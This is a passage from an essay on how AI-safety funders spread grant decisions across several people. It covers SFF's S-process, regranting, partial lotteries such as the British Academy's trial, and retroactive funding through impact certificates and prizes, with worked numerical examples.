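Needing only one supporter should help unusual projects. If each Speculator had an independent 5% chance of backing a proposal and all 40 read it, it would have an 87% chance of getting in. If only five read it, the chance would be 23%. The Speculators may also share tastes, because Tallinn or an SFF adviser chose them. According to a comment under the launch post for Lightcone Commons, a recommender can admit an application that no Speculator backed, but then has to evaluate it.

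Speculators sometimes disagree with the recommenders. In 2025 they awarded $235,000 to the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for which the main process later recommended $85,000. Across the round, they paid out $590,000 more than the recommenders thought those projects should get. Speculators had already awarded about a fifth of the $34.33 million that the round recommended, so they influence the size of grants as well as who is considered.

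### Evaluators, regrantors and public reviewers

Lightcone Commons, Manifund's regranting programme and grantmaking.ai are newer schemes that also divide decisions among several people. Grantmaking.ai publishes applications so that anyone can comment on them.

| Scheme | Deciders | How they share decisions | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, 2026 main round | 12 recommenders and 2 funders | Funders set each recommender's share | $63.13m recommended |
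| Lightcone Commons, first round | 15 evaluators and several funders | Funders follow evaluators or choose projects themselves | About $45m expected |
| Manifund regranting | 22 regrantors | Each spends a separate budget | $5.1m in 331 grants |
| grantmaking.ai, first round | 3 reviewers | Reviewers choose, with public comments to consult | $1m in 33 grants |

On Lightcone Commons, funders can rank projects, as the evaluators do, or rank the evaluators. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $10 million would contribute at most $100,000 to a project, and one with $5 million would contribute at most $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000 alone. The first pays about $67,000 in total and the second about $83,000.

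Unlike SFF, Lightcone Commons has no tracks or compulsory meetings, and evaluators can ignore subjects they don't know. But its staff rate each application from one to five stars before the evaluators read it. Starting from the same ratings may make the fifteen evaluators agree more than they otherwise would, much as reviewers moved towards the invented scores in the experiment by Lane and colleagues.

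Its direct grants create a subtler pressure to agree with the evaluators. An invited grantor can immediately give a project $10,000, and gets the money back if the next round allocates at least that much to the project. Grantors who predict the evaluators' tastes can keep making grants, while those with unusual tastes run out of money. Funders can reduce this pressure by partly refunding grants that nearly qualify, or by topping up the budgets of grantors they trust.

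Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* now links to a report on the first round's grants. Evaluators can also publish their funding orders and how much of each recommendation was filled, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*. If several evaluators published these, outsiders could compare their judgments.

Regranting is an older way to spread decisions. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave more than a hundred people budgets to make grants of their own choosing. This protected the fund against one person's bad judgment, but all the money came from one fortune, and the programme ended when FTX went bankrupt.

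Manifund's regrantors often back the same projects. *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants, worth $2.0 million, in the cycle from spring 2025 to spring 2026. Of the 20 projects that received the most, 12 had more than one regrantor, and those 12 received over half the money. Overlap is a little higher in the top 20 than across all projects, because having several backers helps a project reach the list.

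The largest total, $365,000, went to Forethought, which researches how to navigate the arrival of superintelligent AI. Five regrantors supported it in the same month. Neel Nanda, who gave $200,000, had asked Forethought to apply. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 and said its work had influenced his own research. That experience is a separate reason to support Forethought, so his agreement with Nanda is better evidence in its favor than if one had followed the other.

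Some regrantors do look for funding gaps. Two who supported Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs Lightcone Commons and the forum LessWrong, said the organization had trouble getting money from the usual funders. The gap was only partial, since SFF had recommended $1,311,000 for Lightcone in 2025.

The founders of grantmaking.ai wanted to help new donors find small projects outside insiders' networks. Of 581 applications, the reviewers endorsed 91 and the scheme funded 33, with an average grant of about $30,000. At least 58 endorsed projects therefore got nothing, which suggests that the scheme had too little money to fund every project the reviewers liked. In *We're building grantmaking.ai*, the team said it hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well, but by November it had not announced a second round.

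Public reviews let a donor see whether three people support a project for different reasons or are repeating the same argument. But they can also make reviewers copy one another or avoid unpopular opinions. The team worried about popularity contests, harmful public criticism and poor reviews that might lead donors to fund damaging projects.

### One network in several places

All three of grantmaking.ai's reviewers, Gavin Leech, Ryan Kidd and Marcus Abramovitch, are also Manifund regrantors. Another regrantor, Richard Ngo, evaluates for Lightcone Commons. An applicant to all three schemes might therefore get fewer new opinions than expected.

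Funders sometimes choose deciders for their connections. Lightspeed Grants, an earlier programme from Lightcone Infrastructure, picked about five evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and people who could vouch for those applicants. These connections help evaluators check claims quickly, but the evaluators may all call the same people for references, and an applicant nobody knows starts at a disadvantage with every evaluator.

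Mowshowitz hopes the S-Process will help new donors avoid bureaucratic regranting organisations that "make correlated mistakes". It might, because one recommender can support a project without persuading a committee, but only if the recommenders don't all rely on the same sources.

### When discussion brings scores together

One 2026 recommender initially set curves that gave no value to any grant above $1.7 million, then raised the limit for some applicants after the recommender who wrote *SFF is very suboptimal* objected. The objector presents the change as a correction, but someone who was probably the first recommender replied that the original curves made more sense in context. An outsider comparing only the final curves would see agreement and miss the dispute. SFF's staff could find a record of it because the software saves every edit.

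Recommenders also compete for the funders' trust. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* contrasts this with giving money to a foundation and mostly deferring to it. Competition gives recommenders a reason to investigate carefully and explain themselves, but also a reason to favour projects the funders already like. An SFF recommender doesn't know the size of their budget until the end, so unpopular recommendations may reduce their influence over all the other grants.

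### When one enthusiast backs a harmful project

Separate budgets also increase the risk of the unilateralist's curse, because one enthusiast is enough to fund a harmful project. Suppose each of twelve recommenders has an independent 10% chance of backing a harmful project and a 20% chance of backing a good but unusual one:

| Project | One backer is enough | Two backers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 72% | 34% |
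| Good but unusual | 93% | 73% |

Requiring a second backer more than halves the risk from the harmful project and lowers the good one's chance of funding by about a fifth. The rule could make sense for projects that might do serious damage, such as research that could help attackers. For an ordinary theory project, where the main risk is wasted money, one backer is probably enough.

A veto is a much blunter safeguard. If each of the nine organisations on SFC's panel independently opposed 10% of good projects, at least one would object to 61% of them. SFC did not give them a veto, but it exercised one itself when it declined to facilitate some recommended grants. According to a summary of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-process recommendations announcement*, the fund's early process also included a veto. Funders would do better to publish the grounds for a veto before a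 round opens, so that recommenders don't spend weeks on projects that the administrator won't process.

### What extra opinions cost

If twelve SFF recommenders each worked the expected 30 hours, they would spend 360 hours on a round, and Mowshowitz has sometimes spent several times his 30 hours. Lightcone Commons estimates that evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and 20 to 30 hours in each later round. It charges a 5% fee, with a discount for large funders. The full fee on $45 million would be $2.25 million, about as much as four average grants in SFF's 2026 main round.

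That could be good value if the evaluators prevent a few bad grants or find a few excellent projects. Small rounds are harder to justify. If each of grantmaking.ai's 581 applications took four hours to write, applicants spent about 70 hours per grant awarded. Reusing applications reduces this time, and Lightcone Commons imported some applications from grantmaking.ai, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

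### Signs that deciders really differ

A funder can test its deciders with records it already has:

- **Remove one person and run the allocation again.** In the earlier example, giving Recommender 1 the whole $200,000 would take all $91,000 away from project C. If Recommender 2 had the same curves as Recommender 1, removing either would change nothing.
- **Compare what each would do with the whole budget.** This avoids mistaking a project that someone else has already paid for with one that a decider dislikes.
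- **Look for grants that only one decider supported.** If there are none over several rounds, separate budgets may be adding little. If they all come from one person, the others may be interchangeable.
- **Check where the ideas came from.** Deciders who find applicants through different people are more likely to notice different projects.
- **Ask for forecasts.** Two people who rank projects differently may still share the assumption that matters most, such as when powerful AI will arrive.

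SFF's 2025 results allow a rough version of the second and third tests. The Main and Freedom tracks both contributed to 46 of the 88 grants, but often in very different amounts. Adding up the smaller of their two contributions to each grant gives $4.5 million in common, about 30% of what each track recommended. Another 33 grants had support from only one of the three tracks. These figures suggest that the tracks differ in what they would fund, though they also reflect Tallinn's weights and the way the algorithm shares costs. SFF could remove both effects by rerunning the round from the recommenders' first curves.

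## Awarding some grants by lottery

A funder that can't find reviewers with different views can use a *partial lottery*, in which reviewers screen proposals for quality and a random draw picks the winners from those that pass. The draw doesn't depend on anyone's forecast about AI or taste in research, so it can't repeat a reviewer's mistake, though the screening still can.

### Where to put the draw

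The simplest design gives every proposal that passes screening an equal chance of funding. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used it since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support potentially transformative research. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, uses it for small grants.

Other funders draw lots only among proposals that peer review has neither clearly accepted nor clearly rejected. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes one such method. It estimates a range of plausible ranks for each proposal, then holds a draw among proposals whose range crosses the provisional funding line. The Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas Programme picks twelve projects by peer review and then draws twelve more from the other high-quality applications, according to Horizons'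 *An almost fair system under stress*.

In both designs, a slightly higher score can move a proposal from certain rejection into the draw. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) tested existing designs on reviews from two AI conferences and the SNSF, and found that changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points.

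One proposed design makes each proposal's chance of funding rise steadily with its score. Suppose four proposals score 9, 7, 4 and 2 out of 10, and there is money for two. Setting each chance at 2 × score/10 − 0.6, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1, gives 100%, 80%, 20% and 0%. If the third proposal's score rises from 4 to 5, the funder has to subtract 0.7 instead of 0.6 to stay within budget, and that proposal's chance rises from 20% to 30%. The drawback is that weighting the chances by score allows reviewers' biases to affect the draw again.

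### Can reviewers rank sound proposals?

Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, argued that experts can screen out infeasible or badly conceived proposals but can't tell which of the sound ones are best. They suggested that a funder with money for 10% of applications should choose the winners by lottery from roughly the top 20% to 30%. The low agreement among reviewers of strong applications supports their argument. They also cite an Australian study which concluded that 59% of funded grants could have gone unfunded because of random variation in scores.

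The claim that reviewers "can't rank" is probably too strong, though. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, compared ways of choosing papers for a second chance from 10,625 that a leading machine learning conference had rejected. The papers with the highest average review scores later ranked 6.6 percentile points higher for citations than a random selection would have. But the random selection came from all the rejected papers, including poor ones, so some of the advantage may reflect reviewers' ability to tell poor work from sound work, an ability Fang and Casadevall accept that reviewers have.

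Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) proved in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* that a funder with a complete statistical model of its reviews never needs to randomise, because some fixed choice does at least as well on average. An argument for a lottery must therefore depend on something the model leaves out, such as a bias of unknown size, or on a separate benefit, such as saving time.

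### The cost of competing

Writing proposals takes time away from research. In *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, Gross and Bergstrom (2019) used the economics of contests to estimate how much research time a funding programme wastes this way.

A simplified version of their model shows how a lottery could help. Suppose reviewers judge perfectly, project values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and there is money for one project in ten. Researchers with projects worth more than 90 compete for the grants, and competition pushes each to give up research worth about 90 to write a winning proposal. The average funded project is worth 95, so the net gain is only about 5 per grant.

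Now suppose the best half of the projects enter a draw, each with a 20% chance of a grant. Qualifying is worth an effort of only about 10, which is 20% of the value of the weakest qualifying project. The five entrants for each grant put in a combined effort of 50, and the average winner is worth 75, so the net gain per grant is 25.

The lottery does better here only because the calculation counts applicants' time. The projects the lottery funds are worse on average, and the loss would be larger if a few alignment projects were worth far more than the rest. Reviewers' mistakes also reduce the time applicants waste in an ordinary competition, since extra polish is less likely to win them a grant.

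A lottery may not save applicants much time. Liu, Choy and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed Explorer Grant applicants and received 126 replies. Three-quarters said the lottery did not change how long they spent on the application, and 16% said they spent less time. Applicants still had to convince a panel before entering the draw.

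### The British Academy's trial

In 2022 the Academy began a three-year trial with its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000 each. Its Fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the Academy then awards all the grants by a draw among those that do.

About 60% of applicants qualify for the draw, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Applications rose from about 600 a round to over 1,100, and the Academy extended the trial to 2028. In the 2025–26 awards, over 1,200 applicants competed for 244 grants, a success rate of 19%. If 60% still qualified, each of them had about a 32% chance in the draw, down from about 45% in 2024 because more people applied.

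The lottery probably caused only part of this growth. *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change…* (Thomas, Barnett and Emond, 2025) compared the scheme with two Academy fellowships and attributed about 500 extra applicants a year to the change. The Academy's own figures imply a rise of about 1,000 a year across two annual rounds. The study's estimate may be lower because it averaged over earlier, smaller rounds, or because the fellowships grew too. Emond runs research awards at the Academy, so the evaluation isn't fully independent.

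The mix of winners also changed, but much of that change came from who applied. Asian and Asian British researchers' share of applications rose from 13% to 19%, and their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. If their success relative to other applicants had stayed the same, their larger share of applications would have raised their share of awards to about 16%.

Broader figures in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) suggest that selection had a larger effect. Non-white researchers rose from 25% to 35% of applicants and from 19% to 34% of winners. Their larger share of applicants would account for about half of the rise among winners. The rest came from a higher success rate, which could reflect the screening, the draw or luck. Publishing each group's pass rate would help to separate these explanations.

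The effect on institutions was small. Researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, together with independent scholars, made up 87% of award holders, up from 85%. Some universities won these grants for the first time.

Nobody knows yet whether the lottery has improved or harmed the research. The Academy extended the trial partly because its grants last up to two years, which left too little time to assess results. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) warn in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* that a proper experiment on research quality would need large samples and a long time. For example, if 10% of grants chosen by ranking led to a major success, compared with 15% of those chosen by lottery, a funder would need about 700 grants of each kind for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

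### How much other funders leave to chance

At most other funders, reviewers and staff still make most of the decisions. The New Zealand panels rejected 308 of 394 applications between 2013 and 2019, and the draw selected 56 of the remaining 86. Reviewers therefore made 91% of the rejections.

In the Volkswagen Foundation's first lottery in 2017, 119 of 594 applications reached the jury. The jury approved 17 directly, and 85 went into the draw. According to DORA (2025), an initiative to reform research assessment, programme directors chose the 119, so the foundation's staff had already turned down four-fifths of the applicants. Knoke's *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* reports that researchers monitoring the scheme found that the grantees were a more diverse group.

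Swiss panels drew lots even less often. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* reports that they did so for 8 of 134 applications. According to *Drawing lots as a tie-breaker*, published by the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), the foundation allowed draws in all its schemes after a pilot from 2018 to 2020, but expected them to affect very few applications.

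| Scheme | Applications | Entered the draw |
|---|---|---|
| British Academy small grants | Over 1,100 a round | About 60% |
| New Zealand Explorer Grants, 2013–2019 | 394 | 22% |
| Volkswagen Foundation, 2017 | 594 | 14% |
| Swiss fellowships | 134 | 6% |

Freiraum, a German scheme for innovation in university teaching, holds its lottery before peer review rather than after it. In 2024, applicants submitted 5,792 eligible outlines of up to 1,500 characters. A lottery selected 500, 461 of those applicants wrote full proposals, and reviewers picked 152. Luebber, Krach and colleagues estimated that this cost 68% less than asking everyone for a full proposal (*Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, 2025). Women's share of awards rose from 38% in 2022 to 47% in 2024, but the 2022 round accepted applications on a first-come, first-served basis, so the comparison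 isn't with ordinary peer review.

Holding the lottery before review keeps reviewers' tastes out of the early cuts. But it also discards 91% of proposals regardless of quality, which would be a serious loss in a field with few excellent ones.

### A 45% chance for each proposal that passes

The British Academy's 2024 figures are a useful example for alignment. Schulz (2024) reported that 60% of applications passed and the Academy funded 27% of all applications, so each one that passed had a 27/60 = 45% chance of being funded.

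Suppose an alignment funder receives 100 theory proposals and 100 proposals for experiments on current models, and the two groups are equally good on average. Its reviewers share an assumption that makes them underrate theory, so they pass 40 theory proposals and 80 experiments. If a lottery then funds 54 of those 120, it will fund 18 theory proposals and 36 experiments on average. The lottery doesn't correct the reviewers' bias, because the 60 theory proposals they screened out never enter it.

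The funder could change the result by moving the threshold. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of proposal, and that there is money for 54 grants:

| Share that passes | Chance in the draw | Theory grants | Experiment grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (ranking, with no draw) | 100% | 10 | 44 |
| 60% | 45% | 18 | 36 |
| 90% | 30% | 25 | 29 |
| 100% (lottery only) | 27% | 27 | 27 |

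With a 60% threshold, the lottery removes about half of the bias that ranking would produce. A looser threshold removes more bias but admits more weak proposals. Having a different group set the threshold might help, unless its members share the same assumption. Davies and Ingram, in *Sceptics and champions*, ask whether partial lotteries just move human bias to the step where the threshold is set, and in this example all the remaining bias comes from that step.

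A funder that already doubts a particular assumption can respond more directly by reserving part of its budget for agendas that would work if the assumption were false. A lottery is more useful against biases the funder hasn't identified.

### Letting one reviewer rescue a proposal

Some funders let a single reviewer overrule the panel, a right known as a golden ticket. The Danish foundation Villum Fonden has given each reviewer in one of its programmes a golden ticket since 2017. In principle, this could save a theory proposal that most reviewers misjudge.

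Wang's results are discouraging for golden tickets. Among the rejected conference papers, those with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a random selection, and 7.8 percentile points worse than those with the highest average scores. But reviewers might be more careful with a single ticket than with high scores. Average citations also can't show whether golden tickets find the occasional breakthrough. If the whole panel shares an assumption, no one may use a ticket on a proposal that challenges it.

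### Objections to a lottery in alignment

Awarding grants by lottery discards expert judgment, which is a serious loss when a program officer has spent two months investigating a proposal. An equal-chance lottery therefore suits open calls with many short applications better than Coefficient Giving's usual grants.

Lotteries also suit small grants better than large ones, because luck averages out over hundreds of small grants but not over one very large one. Coefficient Giving could not sensibly have given Resolution a 45% chance of $160 million. Drawing lots for renewals would also be hard on organisations with staff to pay. New Zealand's grants are fixed at NZ$150,000 and account for 2% of the council's annual spending, which is a more suitable scale for a first trial.

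Proposals need a separate check for potential harm before the draw, because a feasible and original proposal can still help attackers. Publishing the grounds for exclusion would make it harder for reviewers to use this check to reject research they simply dislike.

AI makes it easy to submit many applications. Suppose someone uses it to write ten proposals, each with a 30% chance of passing review and then a 45% chance in the draw. If the results are independent, that person has a 77% chance of winning at least one grant. Fang and Casadevall's rule of one application per person per draw would prevent this, provided the funder checks identities.

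Limiting each person to one application wouldn't stop a thousand people from each sending one. If 1,000 ordinary applicants compete for 270 grants and 600 pass screening, each of the 600 has a 45% chance. If another 1,000 people apply and 300 of them pass, that chance falls to 30%. Ranking has a similar weakness, since Gross and Bergstrom's model relies on good ideas being easier to turn into strong proposals, which may no longer be true. A short video call before the draw would help catch applicants who can't explain their own plans.

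### What an alignment funder could try

The published selection processes of Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and the Alignment Project don't mention awarding grants by lottery. It is unclear whether any smaller alignment funder has tried it.

A lottery would have suited Grantmaking.ai's first round, because its reviewers endorsed 91 projects and it had money for 33. Each endorsed project would have had a 36% chance of funding, and the reviewers would not have had to choose among them. But they had already turned down 490 applications, so a lottery would have affected only about a tenth of the rejections. The Alignment Project would face the same limit if it drew lots among its 101 shortlisted proposals.

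A lottery could also test the reviewers. Before the draw, they could rank the proposals that passed and seal the ranking. The funder would then pay for projects from the top, middle and bottom of the list, and could later check whether those near the top had done better. If so, it could go back to choosing grants by rank. The funder could also follow the losing applicants to see how much difference the grants made, since only chance separated them from the winners.

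## Paying for results after the fact

A funder can wait and pay for finished work according to its judged value, which is called *retroactive funding*, instead of choosing among proposals by lottery. This could help unusual ideas, because a reviewer who would have rejected a strange theory as a proposal can still reward it once it works. But someone has to pay for the work in the meantime, and that person will want to know what the funder is likely to reward.

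### Who pays, and when

An *impact certificate* is a tradable claim to the credit for a piece of work and to any later payment for it. A market in certificates works like this:

1. A researcher describes a project, issues certificates for it and decides what share to keep.
2. Investors buy the rest, and the researcher spends their money on the work.
3. Investors can sell their certificates to someone else before the project ends.
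4. After an agreed period, a final buyer, or a panel the buyer has chosen, puts a value on the results.
5. The buyer pays that amount to whoever holds the certificates, who get nothing if the project was worthless.

For example, William Howard built Manifolio, a tool that calculates how much to bet on a forecasting site. He kept 25% of the certificates, and six investors paid $4,000 for the rest. The final buyers valued the project at $9,200, so the investors received $6,900 and Howard received $2,300. A prize for finished work has no investors, so the researcher covers the costs until the judges decide.

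Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's advisers on MIRI, was an early advocate of certificates. In 2015 he and Katja Grace, who studies forecasts about AI, offered small sums to buy the credit for completed projects. They were the judges as well as the buyers.

Cryptocurrency developers later tried retroactive funding on a much larger scale. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, rewards software and other work that has already benefited its users. In its third round, which ended in January 2024, more than 100 chosen voters divided 30 million of the network's tokens among 501 projects. Nobody could examine that many projects closely, and in the next round Optimism had voters decide how much various measures of use should count. Alignment has no comparable measure, since few researchers would accept downloads as proof that a technique makes AI safer.

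### How the last buyer affects the first investor

Suppose a project costs $10,000 and has a 25% chance of working. If it works, a buyer who likes it will pay $60,000. An investor who thinks the buyer is 80% likely to like it sees a 20% chance of payment. That chance is worth $12,000 on average, which is more than the project costs, so the investor backs it.

Now suppose the investor thinks this buyer dislikes the whole approach and is only 20% likely to pay even if the project works. The chance of payment falls to 5% and the expected payment to $3,000, so the investor doesn't fund the project, even though the research is the same. The buyer never sees a proposal, so no one records a rejection.

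More buyers can help, provided they make up their own minds:

| Final buyers | Chance of payment | Expected payment | Does the investor back it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, 80% likely to pay for success | 20% | $12,000 | Yes |
| One, 20% likely to pay | 5% | $3,000 | No |
| Three independent buyers, each 20% likely | 12% | $7,300 | No |
| Five independent buyers, each 20% likely | 17% | $10,100 | Just |
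| Five buyers who all follow one adviser, 20% likely | 5% | $3,000 | No |

Investors try to predict what the final buyer will value, so if one buyer dominates, their bets again depend on a shared judgment, which retroactive funding was supposed to avoid. If every funder in Manifund's table bought alignment certificates in proportion to its 2026 budget, investors would face about three effective buyers and would have good reason to spend a lot of time studying the opinions of Coefficient Giving's program officers.

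Investors can also misjudge what the buyer will value. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, suggested that buyers publish a short first impression of each project before anyone invests. Alexander replied that his last ordinary grant round had drawn about 500 projects, and that writing something about each would take longer than judging them the traditional way. Publishing first impressions would also give investors an opinion that the buyer was meant to withhold until the results were in.

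### Eighteen forecasting projects

In 2023 Alexander and Manifold Markets, a forecasting company, tested a small impact market. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Announcing Forecasting Impact Mini-Grants*, Alexander committed $20,000, and other people could add to that or compete with him for the certificates. Investors put $33,220 into 18 projects. About six months later, five judges, including Alexander, valued the results, and he offered to pay the median valuation.

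Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini Grants Results* reports that the judges' valuations came to $21,125, or 64 cents for each dollar invested. Only one project made money for its investors. Alexander and Austin Chen of Manifold then offered another $10,000 for two projects they especially liked, which raised the total to about $31,000 and the number of profitable projects to three. Four examples show the range:

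| Project | Investors' stake | What it cost them | Final payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| University course on rationality and effective altruism | 100% | $300 | $7,500 |
| OPTIC, a student forecasting tournament | Largest investor's share | $3,306 | $6,072 |
| Manifolio | 75% | $4,000 | $6,900 |
| Study of forecasts of long-term effects | Almost 100% | $3,000 | $2,000 |

The judges disagreed most about Devansh Mehta's attempt to build an impact market for investigative journalism in India. Marcus Abramovitch, who later reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai, valued it at $50,000 because he saw a 5% to 10% chance that it would be worth over $1 million. The median of the five judges' valuations was $1,000, while the average would have been at least $10,000 from his valuation alone. Using the median gave his valuation almost no weight, whereas he could have bought the certificates himself if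 the five judges had been separate buyers.

Alexander thought the trial had failed Mehta because the project was unfinished and the judges had resorted to guessing how it would turn out. He offered Mehta and his main investor a choice between $1,000 immediately and up to $10,000 later if the project succeeded. Waiting made sense if they thought they had more than a 10% chance of getting the full amount.

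In Manifold Markets' *Austin's Scores*, Chen wrote that someone could persuade him to change any of his valuations by a factor of two in either direction, though he was somewhat more confident in his ranking. A twofold error would turn a $60,000 payment into anything from $30,000 to $120,000, and the expected payment in the example from $12,000 into anything from $6,000 to $24,000. That difference is enough to decide whether an investor backs a project.

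Chen also felt that a project's costs had influenced him more than its effects. This would be a serious problem in a larger market. If judges paid about $10,000 for a success that had cost $10,000, an investor with a 20% chance of success would get back $2,000 on average. Buyers would have to pay at least five times the project's cost when it works to make it worth backing, and they may feel overcharged.

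### Did hindsight improve the judging?

The best evidence that it did is that Chen changed his mind. He thought three projects accounted for almost all of the value, and he had initially doubted two of them. He hadn't expected anyone to finish something like Manifolio, and he had thought the Base Rate Times, a news site built on prediction markets, looked like a scam. If he had been the only grantmaker at the start, he might well have rejected both.

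Nobody invested in the Base Rate Times at its founder's minimum valuation of $20,000, and he built it with his own money. The judges later valued it at $6,000. Chen concluded that investors, himself included, had not been very good at picking winners. He thought Alexander had chosen better projects in an earlier ordinary grant round, though that round had more money and may have attracted stronger applicants.

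The best return in the trial went to a course that taught the judges' own ideas. The judges had a real result to reward, since the course drew 60 students when its teacher had expected about 10, but they had no evidence yet of what the students would do with what they learned. One reader called it parody that a panel of rationalists had judged talking about rationality to be hugely valuable without waiting for final outcomes. Alexander replied that the trial had to be short and that a lasting market could wait for better evidence. Even so, investors who noticed which project did best would have learned something about the judges' tastes as well as about good research.

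The pool of investors was also small, because only accredited investors, who are mostly wealthy, could take part. A relative of the founder supplied $7,400 of the largest investment, $8,000 to subsidise markets on the betting site Polymarket, so little of it reflected an outside judgment. Another reader pointed out that, with a marginal tax rate of about 50%, he could nearly double his money by giving it straight to a charity.

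### Prizes for alignment research

Alignment funders have mostly used prizes instead of certificates. Several of these were contests for new essays, which reward a finished piece of writing but ask for it in advance:

| Prize | Entries | Money | Organiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round, 2017 | Over 40 | $15,000 to six winners | Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Christiano |
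| AI Worldviews Contest, 2022–23 | No total published | $225,000 to six winners | Open Philanthropy |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | 118 | Seven prizes of $5,000 to $16,000, and five of $1,000 | Contest team with a panel of judges |
| Corrigibility Research Fund, 2026 | No entry needed | $75,000 so far | One manager at Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Inspection prize, from 2026 | Open, with no deadline | $5 million to $20 million planned | Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) |

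*AI alignment prize winners and next round*, *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* and *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* each describe a prize contest for finished work. Two organisers of the 2017 prize have also judged alignment work for other funders. Before the 2023 AI Alignment Awards, one researcher worried that two of the senior judges believed only a scientific revolution could solve alignment, and wondered how they would treat less radical entries. Contestants had the same reason as investors to guess what the judges believed.

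Open Philanthropy used its contest to look for arguments that might change its views on when powerful AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. This is one of the few cases of a large funder paying people to attack its shared assumptions. But entrants had to persuade people working on Open Philanthropy's behalf, and six essays can only slightly offset the influence of a whole grant programme.

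The Corrigibility Research Fund is closer to true retroactive funding. Its manager, Max Harms, gave $27,000 to six researchers in July 2026 and announced another $48,000 on 30 September. He hopes to award more than $60,000 in December. Researchers don't have to apply, because Harms looks for good work on forums and in new papers and invites tips. Lightcone Infrastructure formally approves each award.

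Paying for results after the fact spares researchers the paperwork, but they depend on one person noticing their work. In *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, Harms admits with some embarrassment that he missed an impressive paper on corrigibility by Rubi Hudson when it came out the year before. He has since given Hudson's new research group a $20,000 grant.

According to *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026), work incompatible with mainstream machine learning is unlikely to get money. A theorist who rejects deep learning would therefore face the same obstacle as in Open Philanthropy's calls. But Harms welcomes rival accounts of corrigibility and has set aside prize money for one of its critics. He also excludes his colleagues at MIRI from all awards.

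SFF's inspection prize rewards starting safety inspections between leading AI companies. The Chinese news report *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026) describes three roles. An independent, non-governmental group with experience auditing AI runs the inspection. A rival company works as the group's contractor, providing experts and computing power. The company under inspection agrees to let them look for risks that exist before a model's release, such as leaks or an AI escaping from its test environment.

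Manifund reports that Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and up to $5 million more at a rate of one dollar for every two from other funders, so reaching the full $20 million would take $10 million from others. It is fairly easy to check whether an inspection happened, so Tallinn's and SFF's views about alignment should affect the outcome less than they would for a theory prize, although it is harder to judge whether the inspection made anyone safer. A company can also refuse to take part, and a prize for the inspectors can't force it to let them in.

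### Where paying afterwards could add a new judgment

Retroactive funding works best when results are easier to judge than plans. A tool for verifying what AI hardware is doing either passes or fails a test, and IFP, a US think tank, recommends philanthropic prizes for verification technology. But in *AI safety prizes*, Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize. He considers an alternative prize, perhaps worth billions of dollars, that a team would win only if a diverse panel agreed with high confidence that it had solved the problem. He thinks many smaller advances are more likely, so a single prize at the end would not be the best approach.

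Having several independent buyers would also help. Alexander saw this as the answer to investors guessing his preferences, and his next market came closer to it. It had five possible buyers: the following year's round of his own grants, SFF, the Long-Term Future Fund, and two other funds run by EA Funds, for animal welfare and effective altruism's infrastructure. But the animal welfare fund was unlikely to buy alignment research, and Alexander was himself an SFF recommender in 2024, so the five buyers probably offered only two or three separate opinions about alignment.

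Finally, the investors need information that the buyer lacks. A former supervisor might know that an obscure theorist is unusually good and back her when a program officer wouldn't. Regrantors can also use private knowledge, without predicting a later payment, so a certificate market is worth its extra complexity only if it funds better projects or brings in new money.

### Unseen successes, uncharged losses and unpaid rent

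Judges may be unable to tell whether a safety method succeeded. If a company uses a new training technique and its AI never tries to seize power, the technique may have worked, or the AI may never have been dangerous. Judges would therefore have to reward intermediate results, such as a proof or a successful test on a current model. They would have to decide which of those results matter for more powerful AI, and that decision would depend on many of the same assumptions they relied on when judging plans.

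Waiting longer for better evidence costs investors money. To an investor who wants a 10% annual return, a 20% chance of $60,000 in one year is worth about $10,900 today, but the same chance in six years is worth only about $6,800. The investor would back a $10,000 experiment that finishes next year and reject an equally valuable theory that takes six years. The buyer may also close before paying. The Long-Term Future Fund closed within three years of offering to buy certificates in Alexander's second market. The Corrigibility Research Fund lets good work win again in later years, but can't guarantee that it will exist then.

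Harmful gambles are a more serious problem, because an investor shares in the gains but doesn't pay for the damage. Suppose a $10,000 project has a 20% chance of doing $60,000 worth of good, a 10% chance of doing $500,000 worth of harm, and otherwise does nothing. On average, it does $38,000 more harm than good, before counting its cost. But an investor who expects to be paid for the good outcome would get back $12,000 on average, and can lose only the $10,000 invested. Having several buyers adds the unilateralist's curse, since any one of them could reward the project.

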